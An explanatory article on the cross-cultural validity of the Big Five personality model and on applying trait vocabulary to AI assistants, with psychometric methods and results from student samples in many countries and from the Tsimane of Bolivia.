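# Cross-cultural validity of human personality models for AI assistants used worldwide

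## What is the Big Five, and why apply it to an AI assistant?

The Big Five is a model that describes differences in personality along five broad dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived it during the twentieth century from English words for character, and most personality researchers now accept it as their common framework. In the 2020s, researchers and companies began to apply similar vocabulary to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give assistants personality questionnaires and train or instruct them to be warm, curious or frank. People across the world use these assistants, but the vocabulary comes from one language and a fairly narrow set of populations. It is still unclear whether the model fits people elsewhere, or whether they want the same traits in an assistant.

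### Traits and the five dimensions

A trait is a lasting difference between people in how they tend to think, feel and act. Psychologists contrast it with a state, which is temporary. Someone who snaps at a colleague after a bad night is in an irritable state, but if they have snapped at colleagues, friends and waiters for twenty years, their irritability is a trait. Ordinary people make much the same distinction. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) reviews research in which people saw states as brief and caused from outside, and traits as stable and caused from within. They also wanted to see a behavior more often, and in more kinds of situation, before calling it a trait.

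The everyday examples below come from a study of 375 American undergraduates. John and a colleague compared the students' scores on a Big Five questionnaire with how often the students reported doing particular things.

| Dimension | What it covers | What high scorers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth, depth and originality of a person's mental life | Learning something simply for the joy of it |
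| Conscientiousness | Control of impulses, planning, following rules | Arriving on time; seldom leaving dirty dishes for more than a day |
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, assertiveness, good cheer | Introducing themselves to strangers at a party; seldom keeping quiet when they disagreed |
| Agreeableness | Kindness, trust and modesty, as against antagonism | Consoling a friend who was upset |
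| Neuroticism | Anxiety, sadness and tension, as against emotional stability | Getting upset when somebody was angry with them |

Each dimension is a scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. A common way to measure where someone falls is the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire with 44 short items. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that they are someone who "is talkative" or "tends to be quiet". The extraversion score is the average of eight such answers, with answers to items like "tends to be quiet" reversed so that a 5 counts as a 1.

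The "big" in Big Five refers to the breadth of the dimensions, which psychologists divide into narrower traits called facets. They sometimes disagree about which dimension a facet belongs to. Developers often want an assistant to be warm, for example. Warmth is a facet of extraversion in the NEO PI-R, a leading questionnaire, but it falls under agreeableness in research that starts from trait words.

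### How psychologists arrived at five

The Big Five rests on the lexical hypothesis, the assumption that speakers eventually coin words for the differences between people that matter in daily life. If this is right, a dictionary lists the differences that a community has found worth naming. Goldberg, in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, traces the idea to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who consulted a dictionary in 1884 to estimate how many English words describe character.

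In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged Webster's dictionary for every term that could distinguish one person's behavior from another's. *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (Johnson, 2023) puts their total at 17,953. They then set aside words for passing states (frantic), pure judgments (worthy) and matters only loosely tied to personality (lean), which left about 4,500 trait words. In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell cut these to 35 variables, largely because analyzing more was impractical at the time, and asked people to rate one another on them.

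What turned such ratings into dimensions was factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of items that vary together. The analyst works out how strongly every pair of words correlates across the people rated. People whom others call talkative also tend to get high ratings for assertive and energetic, and low ones for shy. The analyst then looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, the factors, that would reproduce the whole table of correlations. In symbols, a person's rating on word *i* is

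$$x_i = \lambda_{i1}F_1 + \lambda_{i2}F_2 + \dots + \lambda_{i5}F_5 + e_i$$

where each *F* is the person's standing on one factor, each *λ* is a loading, which expresses how strongly the word belongs to that factor, and *e* is whatever the factors leave unexplained. In one study that John and colleagues report, ten psychologists described each of 280 adults after a weekend of observation. "Talkative" had a loading of .85 on extraversion and "quiet" one of −.83. When factors are independent of each other and two words load on only one of them, the correlation that the model predicts between the words is the product of their loadings, here about −.71. The full pattern of loadings is the factor structure.

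Repeated analyses produced the count of five, and several of the people who found it had expected a different number. Cattell believed he had at least a dozen factors. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force, reanalyzed ratings from eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". John Digman, who had argued for ten, checked the older data in 1978. He found clerical errors in two of Cattell's studies and noticed that the older studies matched closely when he used five factors but disagreed when he used six or more. Goldberg later had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, a list far less dependent on Cattell's choices, and found the same five factors.

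The evidence for five factors in English is good, but nobody predicted the number from a theory of the mind. *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, by Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, points out that no developed theory yet explains why there should be five dimensions rather than some other number. Without such a theory, it is hard to know whether to expect the same five in a very different society.

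Factor analysis can also only group the words on the list it is given, so the choice of words can change a factor, as happened with the fifth. Cattell replaced his words about intellect with an intelligence test, and later dropped the test as well. Tupes and Christal worked from the remaining words and called the fifth factor "culture". When other researchers put the missing words back, the factor looked more like intellect, and still others named it openness to experience. Goldberg called the disagreement "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment".

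If the choice of words within English can change a factor this much, the choice of English might matter too. Psychologists test this with two kinds of study, whose names come from anthropology. An etic study applies an existing model to a new culture, usually by translating a questionnaire, while an emic study builds a model from the culture's own terms. The Big Five began as an emic model of English speakers, and it becomes etic when a researcher translates the inventory into Tagalog or Shona. Lexical studies, which repeat the dictionary exercise in another language, are the emic alternative. Saucier and Goldberg's *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* compares English with 12 other languages in this way.

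Many of the original studies used college students, and Gurven and colleagues note that the later cross-cultural ones also relied heavily on urban students. Psychologists call such populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The choice of participants matters because findings that looked universal in these groups have sometimes failed to appear in small-scale societies.

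### How an assistant gets its character

An assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it has no consistent manner and continues text in whatever style it is given. Developers give it a consistent manner through further training. They show it examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own answers from people or other models, and adjust it to make the better-rated kind more likely. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added "character training" at this stage with Claude 3, aiming for traits including curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness.

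Companies also write down how they want their assistants to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior, and the company uses the text in training. OpenAI's public counterpart is the Model Spec. An earlier version specified a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" style as the default when the user had not asked for anything else. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, unrelated to the Big Five, and withdrew most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the cuts, noting that the removed wording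 included "kindness" and "be curious" and arguing that such things are more than matters of style. The underlying disagreement is about whether a trait should be part of an assistant everywhere or a setting for each user to choose.

The last layer comes after training. A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A typical line is "You are a cheerful and patient tutor." Users can add their own requests, within the limits that the business and the model's maker set.

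Trait words therefore serve as training targets and prompt instructions. Researchers also test models for these traits by giving them human questionnaires and scoring their answers. A team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind did this with 18 language models and also used trait words to raise or lower the scores, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). Gregory Serapio-García, one of the lead researchers, warned that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in a task. There is disagreement about what such scores measure in a machine. A "trait profile" can mean either a model's test scores or the dispositions its developer specifies, and these may differ.

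### Describing people and prescribing for a machine

The Big Five was built to describe people. A psychologist who calls someone agreeable is describing how that person differs from others, whereas a developer who writes "be agreeable" is prescribing how one product should behave. According to Goldberg, the model's supporters want a framework for organizing the many ways people differ. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six marks of a human trait: difference between individuals, an inner source, stability over time, consistency across situations, an influence on behavior, and usefulness as a summary of that behavior.

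Factor analysis depends on differences between people. If everyone were equally talkative, ratings of talkativeness would correlate with nothing, and the method would find no extraversion factor. An instruction to be warm sets a level of warmth for a single assistant and requires no such variation. Factor analysis cannot show which level is right.

Each Big Five dimension groups traits that tend to occur together in people, so a designer who uses one as an instruction may also ask for traits they don't want. In the psychologists' ratings of those 280 adults, "kind" loaded at .85 on agreeableness and "fault-finding" at −.52, so a very agreeable person is usually kind and slow to criticize. Someone designing an assistant to review computer code presumably wants it to be kind but also to find a lot of faults. The human pattern doesn't rule out that combination in a machine, but the word "agreeable"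 is a poor way to ask for it.

Trait words express approval or disapproval as well as describing behavior. The social psychologist Dean Peabody separated description from evaluation with sets of four words. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe much the same handling of money, but "thrifty" is praise and "stingy" is criticism. "Generous" and "extravagant" do the same for the opposite habit. When Peabody asked about national character, people largely agreed on what a nation was like but disagreed on whether to admire it. They might call their own nation thrifty and another stingy for the same habit. Goldberg observed that every Big Five dimension except extraversion is strongly tied to this kind of evaluation. A developer who asks for a "frank" assistant is asking for a behavior and assuming that users will like it.

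### Three meanings of "universal"

Someone who asks whether the Big Five holds worldwide may be asking one of three questions. The first is whether people's ratings in countries such as Bolivia and Japan fall into the same five groups. The second is whether scores can be compared across countries. If the average extraversion score were 3.6 in one country and 3.1 in another, people in the first country might be more extraverted, or they might just use the questionnaire differently. The third is whether people in both countries admire the same score, or would want it in an assistant.

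Comparing average levels of a trait across countries depends partly on whether the trait exists in each one. An average for extraversion means little where answers to the extraversion items do not correlate with each other. Even if the items group in the same way in two countries, the averages may not be comparable, because people in one country may judge themselves against more talkative neighbors and so rate themselves lower for the same behavior.

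Desirability is separate from both. Gurven and colleagues describe how the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, regard it as proper to avoid direct confrontation and displays of anger. The Tsimane also like a person who speaks freely, though not too much. These norms of conduct would be the same whether or not Tsimane personality ratings formed five factors. A developer deciding how openly an assistant should contradict a Tsimane user would need to know the norms, and could not learn them from even a clear five-factor result.

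## How is a personality model tested in a new culture?

Most tests of the Big Five outside the West are etic, meaning that researchers translate an English questionnaire and check whether the answers follow the same patterns as in the United States. They run several checks, and a poor result on any of them may mean that traits group together differently in the new culture. But a clumsy translation, a habit of agreeing with statements or a very short questionnaire can produce the same result.

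### Translation

Researchers usually check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One person translates the questionnaire, another translates the result back into the original language, and the researchers compare this version with the original and correct any changes in meaning. Gurven and colleagues used this method with the Tsimane. Gurven and two bilingual assistants translated the Spanish version of the Big Five Inventory into Tsimane, a different translator translated it back into Spanish, and the team discussed each item until they had a workable wording.

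Some items had no equivalent in Tsimane. The language has no word for "radiate" or "enthusiasm", so "radiates enthusiasm" became "You really show to others whatever it is you want". It also has no word for "art", so the item about having few artistic interests became "someone who does not like to play music, sing, tell stories, or draw". The team dropped "has an active imagination" because they found no phrasing that people understood consistently.

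These solutions are reasonable, but they change the questions. An American can have strong artistic interests and never sing or draw. A person who openly shows what they want might be enthusiastic or just frank. If the enthusiasm item then correlates weakly with the other extraversion items, the wording could be at fault, the behavior could matter little in Tsimane life, or it could belong with other traits there, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

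Back-translation catches only some of these problems. Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* compared back-translations from a 2012 European survey with direct checks by native speakers. Back-translation found some flaws, but it also raised a number of false alarms and missed many problems. One likely reason is that a word can come back unchanged and still mean something different to respondents. For example, Gurven and colleagues suspect that Tsimane respondents took "reserved" to mean modest rather than quiet, as intended.

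The answer scale must also be adapted. Only about a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, so a research assistant read the items aloud and showed each person five drawings on a piece of cardboard. The drawing for 1 showed only a person's legs, and the drawing for 5 showed the whole body. Respondents understood the scale after a short tutorial. Even so, Gurven and colleagues note that people in such societies often need concrete questions. Asking people how many of the past seven days they went hunting works better than asking them to rate how often they hunt, but personality items nearly always ask for a general rating.

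### Correcting for acquiescence

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. It also occurs outside remote places. Gurven and colleagues cite figures showing that, on a five-point scale, highly educated German adults lean toward agreement by 0.11 points on average, and those with little or no formal education by 0.25. The Tsimane average was 0.23. Acquiescence also varies by nationality. *Clusters of cultures* cites evidence that people in Spain, Italy and Greece agree more readily than people in Germany, France and England.

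The habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content distorts a factor analysis because people have it to different degrees. Ratings of "talkative" and "tends to be quiet" should correlate negatively. But a respondent who agrees with everything rates both high, and one who agrees with very little rates both low. With enough such respondents, the negative correlation shrinks or even turns positive, and all the other correlations move upward. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that the analysis may then produce a factor on which every item loads in the same direction. A careless analyst could mistake that factor for a trait.

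To correct for a person's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, researchers use pairs of items with opposite meanings. Suppose someone answers 5 to "is relaxed in stressful situations" and 4 to "gets nervous easily" on a scale from 1 to 5. Consistent answers to opposite items should average 3, the midpoint. These average 4.5, so the person leans toward agreement by 1.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 from both answers leaves 3.5 and 2.5. Reversing the nervousness item changes its 2.5 to 3.5, so the person scores slightly calmer than the midpoint on both items. Researchers average the lean over many pairs (15 in the Tsimane study) and subtract that average from all of the person's answers.

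The correction can make a large difference. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, applied it to surveys from 23 low- and middle-income countries. The number of cases in which an item correlated negatively with others meant to measure the same trait fell from 17 to one.

The correction depends on the paired items being true opposites in the new language. If "reserved" means modest, someone can honestly be both reserved and talkative, and an analyst who treats those answers as contradictory will subtract real information. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of wanting to look good, because a person who claims every virtue and denies every fault answers opposite items consistently. Gurven and colleagues checked for this separately by dropping the items with very high or very low average answers.

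A questionnaire's design can also reduce the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. The newer Big Five Inventory-2 has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items on each scale, so acquiescence cancels out in a person's total. It still affects answers to single items, and *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports that analyses of those answers needed a separate factor for it.

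### Internal consistency

Items that measure the same trait should correlate with each other. The standard summary of how well they do so is Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k \cdot r}{1 + (k-1) \cdot r}$$

Researchers often accept an alpha of 0.70 for statistical work but ask for about 0.90 when a decision about an individual, such as university admission, depends on the score.

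Alpha rises with the number of items even when the items are no better. If the average correlation between items (*r*) is 0.15, three items give an alpha of 0.45 / 1.30, or about 0.35, and nine items give 1.35 / 2.20, or about 0.61. Comparing a three-item scale in Ghana with a nine-item scale in Canada would therefore show a large gap even if the items were equally good. Three items need an average correlation of about 0.44 to reach an alpha of 0.70. The average was 0.45 in the American sample that Laajaj and colleagues used as their benchmark, so the target is realistic, but only for items that correlate strongly.

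A scale can also have a low alpha because the trait it measures is broad. A short agreeableness scale that covers kindness, trust and modesty will have a lower alpha than one with three items about kindness. *Measuring single constructs by single items* describes a very short Big Five questionnaire whose agreeableness scale had an alpha of only 0.51. Scores on each of its scales still correlated at more than 0.47 with peer ratings, about as well as scores from a 300-item questionnaire usually do.

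A high alpha can also be misleading. When all the items are worded in the same direction, acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, raises the correlations between them and therefore alpha. Gurven and colleagues found that alpha rose for all five traits when they dropped the 16 reversed items. The Tsimane may have found those items confusing, as people often do with negative wording, but alpha could also have risen because the remaining items were simply measuring acquiescence.

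### Factor structure

Scales can be internally consistent without measuring five separate dimensions. If the extraversion items correlate as strongly with the agreeableness items as with each other, both scales can have acceptable alphas even though the sample shows one broad trait where the model has two. Researchers therefore run a new factor analysis to see which items group together.

In an exploratory analysis, every item may load on every factor, and the data determine the pattern. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, suggest as a rough guide that an item belongs to a factor if its loading there is above 0.5 and its next-highest loading is at least 0.2 lower. The result counts against the model when many items load on the wrong factor or on several at once. A traditional rule for choosing the number of factors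 keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single item. Critics consider this rule too lenient, so the 11 factors it gave for the Tsimane are weak evidence by themselves.

A confirmatory analysis is stricter. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, usually fixes all the other loadings at zero, and measures how far the observed correlations depart from the ones this model implies. One common measure of this, the comparative fit index (CFI), should be above about 0.95.

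The Big Five has trouble passing confirmatory factor analysis even in the United States, where it was developed. In *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996) ran confirmatory analyses on 229 adults and found unimpressive fit, although the data roughly followed the expected five factors. The model fits poorly because traits overlap. A warmth scale, for example, may load on both extraversion and agreeableness, and a model that forbids the second loading will fit badly. A poor confirmatory result in Bolivia or Kenya therefore means little unless the same analysis succeeds in the United States.

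### Rotation towards a reference sample

McCrae and colleagues proposed an alternative that most later studies have used. It deals with the fact that, in factor analysis, the same data permit infinitely many equally good sets of loadings. The factors are like the axes on a map, which can be turned to give every town new coordinates without moving the towns.

Suppose that in the reference sample, "talkative" loads at 0.7 on the first factor and 0 on the second, while "kind" loads at 0 and 0.7. In the new sample, the software returns 0.5 and 0.5 for "talkative" and −0.5 and 0.5 for "kind". Despite this difference, the two results match once the analyst turns the new axes by 45 degrees, which makes the new loadings about 0.7 and 0 for "talkative" and 0 and 0.7 for "kind".

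Procrustes rotation turns the new sample's factors, keeping them at right angles, until their loadings match those of the reference sample as closely as possible. In Big Five research, the reference sample is normally American because the questionnaires were first developed in the United States.

After the rotation, researchers calculate how closely each pair of factors matches. The usual measure is the congruence coefficient. If *x* stands for the loadings of the items on a factor in the reference sample and *y* for their loadings in the new one, the coefficient is

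$$\phi = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \cdot \sum y^2}}$$

Take an invented extraversion factor with five items. Their loadings are 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.0 in the reference sample and 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 in the new one. The second item has almost dropped out, and the last two, which did not belong to the factor before, have moved in. The products add up to 0.88, and the squares to 1.35 and 0.96, so

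$$\phi = \frac{0.88}{\sqrt{1.35 \times 0.96}} \approx 0.77$$

By convention, a congruence coefficient from 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity and one of 0.95 or more means the factors are practically the same, so 0.77 fails. Many personality researchers use 0.90 as their benchmark. These thresholds are based on the judgment of people who work with factor analysis, not theory. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* notes that proposed cut-offs range from 0.80 to 0.95 and that significance tests help little, since they can give a positive result for factors known to differ.

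The coefficient compares the pattern of loadings and ignores their overall size. If every loading in the new sample were half as large as in the reference sample, the coefficient would still be 1, even though the items would be much worse measures of the trait. This helps explain how some African samples in the research that Gurven and colleagues review could have both low alphas and high congruence.

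Procrustes rotation also favors the model under test. It turns the axes to make the new sample look as much like the American one as possible, so some of the match will be due to chance. Chance matters more when there are few items per factor, because a few loadings are easier to line up than many. Laajaj and colleagues also tried every way of pairing the new factors with the old ones and kept the best match. Gurven and colleagues call Procrustes rotation arguably the most forgiving test of the Big Five.

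McCrae and colleagues had a good reason for rotating the factors toward the American pattern, since a test that the model fails even in American samples cannot show much about whether it holds elsewhere. They also found that Chinese and Japanese versions of their questionnaire clearly reproduced the five factors. But with this method, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If a sample misses the benchmark even after the rotation, its answers almost certainly lack the American pattern, whatever the cause. A pass shows that the five factors are one workable description of the answers, though another model might describe them better.

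### Stability and behavior

A factor could pass all these checks and still not be a trait, because a trait must also be stable over time. Researchers test stability by giving the same people the questionnaire again. In Western adults, the two sets of Big Five scores typically correlate at about 0.65. Gurven and colleagues interviewed 34 Tsimane twice, roughly a year apart, and found lower correlations for every trait.

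A retest correlation can be low even if personalities are stable. With a sample of only 34, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.65. If half the variation in a scale's scores is measurement error, even a trait that never changed would give a retest correlation of only about 0.5. A high correlation can also mislead, since someone who agrees with everything this year may well do the same next year.

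The remaining check is whether scores predict anything outside the questionnaire. After each Tsimane interview, the research assistant who had read out the questions rated how talkative, shy and distracted the person had been and how much they had smiled. Extraverts smiled more and seemed less shy, as expected, but so did people who scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness. A useful extraversion score has to predict sociable behavior better than the other four scores do, and here the scores seemed to share one broad source. A person who was shy with the assistant might also have both smiled less and given more timid answers.

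Economists often use income as the outcome. In the United States, conscientious people tend to earn more, but Laajaj and colleagues found no significant link in 10 of the 14 developing countries they examined. The scale may have failed to measure conscientiousness there, or it may have measured the trait well in places where hard work and good organization pay less because jobs and credit are scarce. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher needs evidence from the earlier checks on whether the scale works.

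### Measurement invariance

Suppose a questionnaire does well on all of this in two countries. A researcher who wants to compare the countries' scores needs something more, called measurement invariance, which means that the scale works the same way in both groups. A person's answer to an item depends on their level of the trait roughly like this:

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{trait level} + \text{error}$$

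If a trait level of 0 is the average, the intercept is the expected answer from an average person. Invariance has three levels, and each includes the one above it in the table.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items belong to the same factors | The general structure of the trait, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings are also equal | How strongly the trait relates to other things, such as income |
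| Scalar | The intercepts are also equal | Average scores |

Comparing averages requires the last level. Suppose "is talkative" has the same loading in two countries, but an intercept of 3.6 in one and 3.1 in the other. Two people with the same extraversion would then differ by half a point on the item, perhaps because people in the first country find the word more flattering or because the translator chose a milder one. If the other items differed in the same way, the first country would look more extraverted even if there were no real difference.

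Researchers usually test the levels with confirmatory analyses of both groups together. They first require only that items load on the same factors in both groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits each time. Under one common rule, a level fails if the comparative fit index (CFI) drops by more than 0.010, but researchers don't agree on the cut-offs. Confirmatory analysis has difficulty with overlapping traits, so a Big Five questionnaire may fail at the lowest level for that reason alone. Fischer and Karl describe newer versions of these tests that allow items to load on several factors.

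Congruence coefficients cannot replace these tests. Procrustes rotation compares whole factors and, as Fischer and Karl point out, can establish only the configural level, so individual items may still have quite different loadings even when the coefficient is high. It also doesn't compare intercepts. A congruence of 0.95 therefore doesn't justify ranking countries by their average extraversion.

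When invariance fails, researchers look for the cause. They may find one badly translated item and remove it, or one sample that differs from the rest in education or reading ability. Sometimes the problem affects the whole scale. Fischer and Karl argue that researchers can then legitimately conclude that the groups should not be compared, and they complain that too many see this result and compare them anyway.

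## Where does the Big Five replicate, and where does it not?

The Big Five replicates well in most of the countries where psychologists have tested it, but nearly all the data came from college students. It replicates less well in parts of Africa and South Asia. It did not replicate in the first thorough test in a small society of foragers and farmers, the Tsimane of Bolivia.

### Students in more than 50 countries

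*Universal Features of Personality Traits from the Observer's Perspective* (McCrae, Terracciano and colleagues, 2005) reports how college students in 50 cultures rated someone they knew well on the NEO PI-R. The students rated 11,985 people, about 240 per culture. They had less reason to flatter than if they had rated themselves, and the people they chose were of all ages. The researchers compared the factors in each culture with those from American self-ratings. The American structure was clear in most cultures and recognizable in all of them.

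Gurven and colleagues note that average congruence with the American factors fell below the 0.90 benchmark only in India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria. Openness had the lowest congruence, at 0.53 in Botswana and 0.56 in Nigeria. These values are too low for the students' answers there to have formed the American openness factor. McCrae and Terracciano's team accepted that the Big Five structure might be missing in a minority of cultures.

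The study's only data on older people are students' ratings of them. A factor analysis of ratings partly reflects which traits the raters believe go together, so a Nigerian student's ratings of an uncle may reflect how educated young Nigerians think about character more than what the uncle's generation is like.

In *The Geographic Distribution of Big Five Personality Traits*, Schmitt, Allik and colleagues (2007) had 17,837 people in 56 nations rate themselves on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, as part of an anonymous survey about sexuality. Collaborators translated the inventory into 28 languages and recruited whoever was easy to reach. Most nations contributed around 200 people, and in about 45 nations every participant was a college student.

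Some translation errors remained after back-translation. In the German version, "can be tense" became a phrase meaning "reacting in a somewhat relaxed manner". The team noticed only after collecting the data, and reversed the Austrian, German and Swiss answers to that item. They made similar corrections to the Ukrainian, Malaysian and South Korean data.

Even so, when Schmitt and colleagues pooled the 55 nations outside the United States and rotated their factors towards the American ones, every trait matched very closely, with a congruence of at least 0.98. This was a harder test than most because they analyzed single items. Analyses of the NEO PI-R usually start from its 30 facet scores, each an average of several items, and averaging removes much of the noise.

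The pooled figure hides some variation, however. Africa and South and Southeast Asia together supplied only about 15% of the participants outside the United States, so a different structure there would hardly have changed the total. The figures for separate regions are more informative:

| Region | Average congruence with the US structure |
|---|---|
| Oceania | 0.98 |
| Western Europe | 0.97 |
| Southern Europe | 0.96 |
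| South America | 0.95 |
| East Asia | 0.94 |
| Middle East | 0.94 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.93 |
| Africa | 0.88 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 0.88 |

The East Asian results are perhaps the best evidence for the model. Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese students answered in their own languages, which are unrelated to English, and their answers still closely followed the American pattern. This makes it unlikely that the five factors are only a product of English or related European languages. But these results come from students, and students in Seoul and Chicago have much in common, including years of practice at answering written questions about themselves.

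### Weaker results in Africa and South Asia

A congruence of 0.88 falls just short of the usual cutoff. The scales' low internal consistency was a bigger problem. Gurven and colleagues report that Cronbach's alpha, averaged over the five traits, was 0.62 in Morocco, 0.59 in Tanzania, and 0.48 in both Ethiopia and Congo, all below the standard benchmark of 0.70. Each South American country averaged above that benchmark.

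The inventory has about nine items per trait, so an alpha of 0.48 means that two items for the same trait correlate at only about 0.09 on average, compared with about 0.31 in North America, where alpha averaged 0.80. Congruence doesn't depend on the size of the loadings, so a researcher could still reasonably conclude that the five traits show up weakly in the Ethiopian answers. Using the scores to describe a particular Ethiopian would be much riskier, since roughly half of the variation in them is noise.

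In Africa, the item "has few artistic interests" behaved very differently than in the United States, with an item congruence of 0.19. Schmitt and colleagues found that removing it made little difference to the average, so this one badly worded item does not explain the African results. In both Africa and South and Southeast Asia, the Conscientiousness items loaded on their own factor, but so did items from other scales. The two regions matched each other only moderately, at 0.90, so there is no sign that they share a single "non-Western" structure.

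The language of the questionnaire makes these results harder to interpret. Participants in the seven African countries answered in English or French, and those in Morocco and Ethiopia used an English version with notes explaining difficult words. Limited English could have made their answers less consistent and lowered the alphas. But people who learn English at school also learn which English words belong together, which could have raised the congruence.

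In 2002, Piedmont and colleagues gave a Shona translation of the NEO PI-R to people in Zimbabwe, most of them college students who also spoke English. Gurven and colleagues report that alpha averaged 0.77 across the five traits, with openness lowest at 0.64, and that overall congruence with the American structure was 0.89. Those figures look much better than the ones from Ethiopia or Congo. But the NEO PI-R has 240 items, and its length alone raises alpha. Each of its 30 facet scales has eight items, about as many as a Big Five Inventory scale, and only five of the 30 had an alpha above 0.60.

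Translation is an obvious explanation for the weak facets because Shona has no equivalents for some of the English terms, but it may not be the only one. The students did only slightly better on the English version, though English was their second language and difficulties with it may have limited the improvement.

Students are a small and unusual part of the population in all these countries. Alvergne, Jokela and Lummaa instead studied 65 farming families in Senegal, where most people had little education. They kept only about half of an already shortened questionnaire, which left two or three adjectives for most traits. Their average alpha was 0.64, but with so few items that figure is little help in judging the model.

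### The Tsimane

Gurven and colleagues tested the Big Five among the Tsimane, who live very differently from students. At the time of the study, about 10,000 Tsimane lived in more than 90 villages along rivers in the Bolivian lowlands. They grew plantains, rice, corn and manioc, and fished and hunted for meat. About 40% of adults spoke moderately good Spanish.

Between 2009 and 2010, a Tsimane research assistant interviewed 632 adults in 28 villages with the translated inventory. Their average age was 47, and they averaged 1.2 years of schooling. The researchers later asked 430 adults to rate their spouses on the same items. They used the same 2,793 American students as Schmitt and colleagues for the U.S. comparison, so readers can compare the two studies' results. In each cell of the table, the first number is alpha and the second is congruence with the American factor.

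| Trait | Western Europe | Africa | Tsimane, self-ratings | Tsimane, spouse ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Agreeableness | 0.68 / 0.98 | 0.62 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.53 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.72 |
| Neuroticism | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.38 |
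| Openness | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.69 |

Except on neuroticism, the Tsimane self-ratings were about as internally consistent as the African ones, and they were more consistent on extraversion. But their congruence with the American structure averaged only 0.62, while the African samples averaged 0.88, close to the benchmark. A value this low, even after a rotation that favors a match, is strong evidence that the Tsimane answers do not have the American structure. Chance is also a poor explanation with a sample of 632.

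The neuroticism items are an example of such a failure. Tsimane participants agreed strongly, on average, that they worry about things (4.4 out of 5) and that they stay calm in tense situations (4.6), which are opposites in the American model. Acquiescence could make people agree with both, but correcting for it raised the alpha for neuroticism only from 0.31 to 0.36. Perhaps worry means something different where about a fifth of children die before the age of five, and even a calm parent may worry a great deal.

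The five scores also overlapped heavily. Extraversion correlated at 0.60 with both conscientiousness and openness, and at 0.53 with agreeableness. An exploratory analysis also showed this overlap, with the largest factor accounting for 21% of the variation in the answers and the next for only 5%. When the researchers extracted exactly five factors, each one mixed items from at least four of the Big Five traits.

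In the small group interviewed twice, retest correlations ranged from 0.27 for agreeableness to 0.63 for extraversion. Only the extraversion correlation was close to the typical Western figure.

### Attempts to improve the fit

Gurven and colleagues tried several ways to improve the match. Dropping the 16 reversed items helped most, raising the average congruence to 0.76, still far below 0.90. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because each factor had fewer items. Correcting for acquiescence left the average almost unchanged, at 0.60, improving the match for neuroticism but worsening it for openness.

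The spouse ratings did worse than the self-ratings on most measures, with an average congruence of 0.56, although ratings by someone else had worked well in the 50-culture study. The eight neuroticism items barely correlated with one another (alpha = 0.07).

The Big Five pattern was slightly less clear among Tsimane who had been to school (average congruence 0.58) than among those who had not (0.63). If reading, taking tests and learning to reflect on oneself produced the pattern, it should have been clearer among those with schooling. Congruence was also lower among Spanish speakers (0.56) than among those who spoke no Spanish (0.60). Openness items were more internally consistent among people with schooling, but agreeableness and conscientiousness items were less so.

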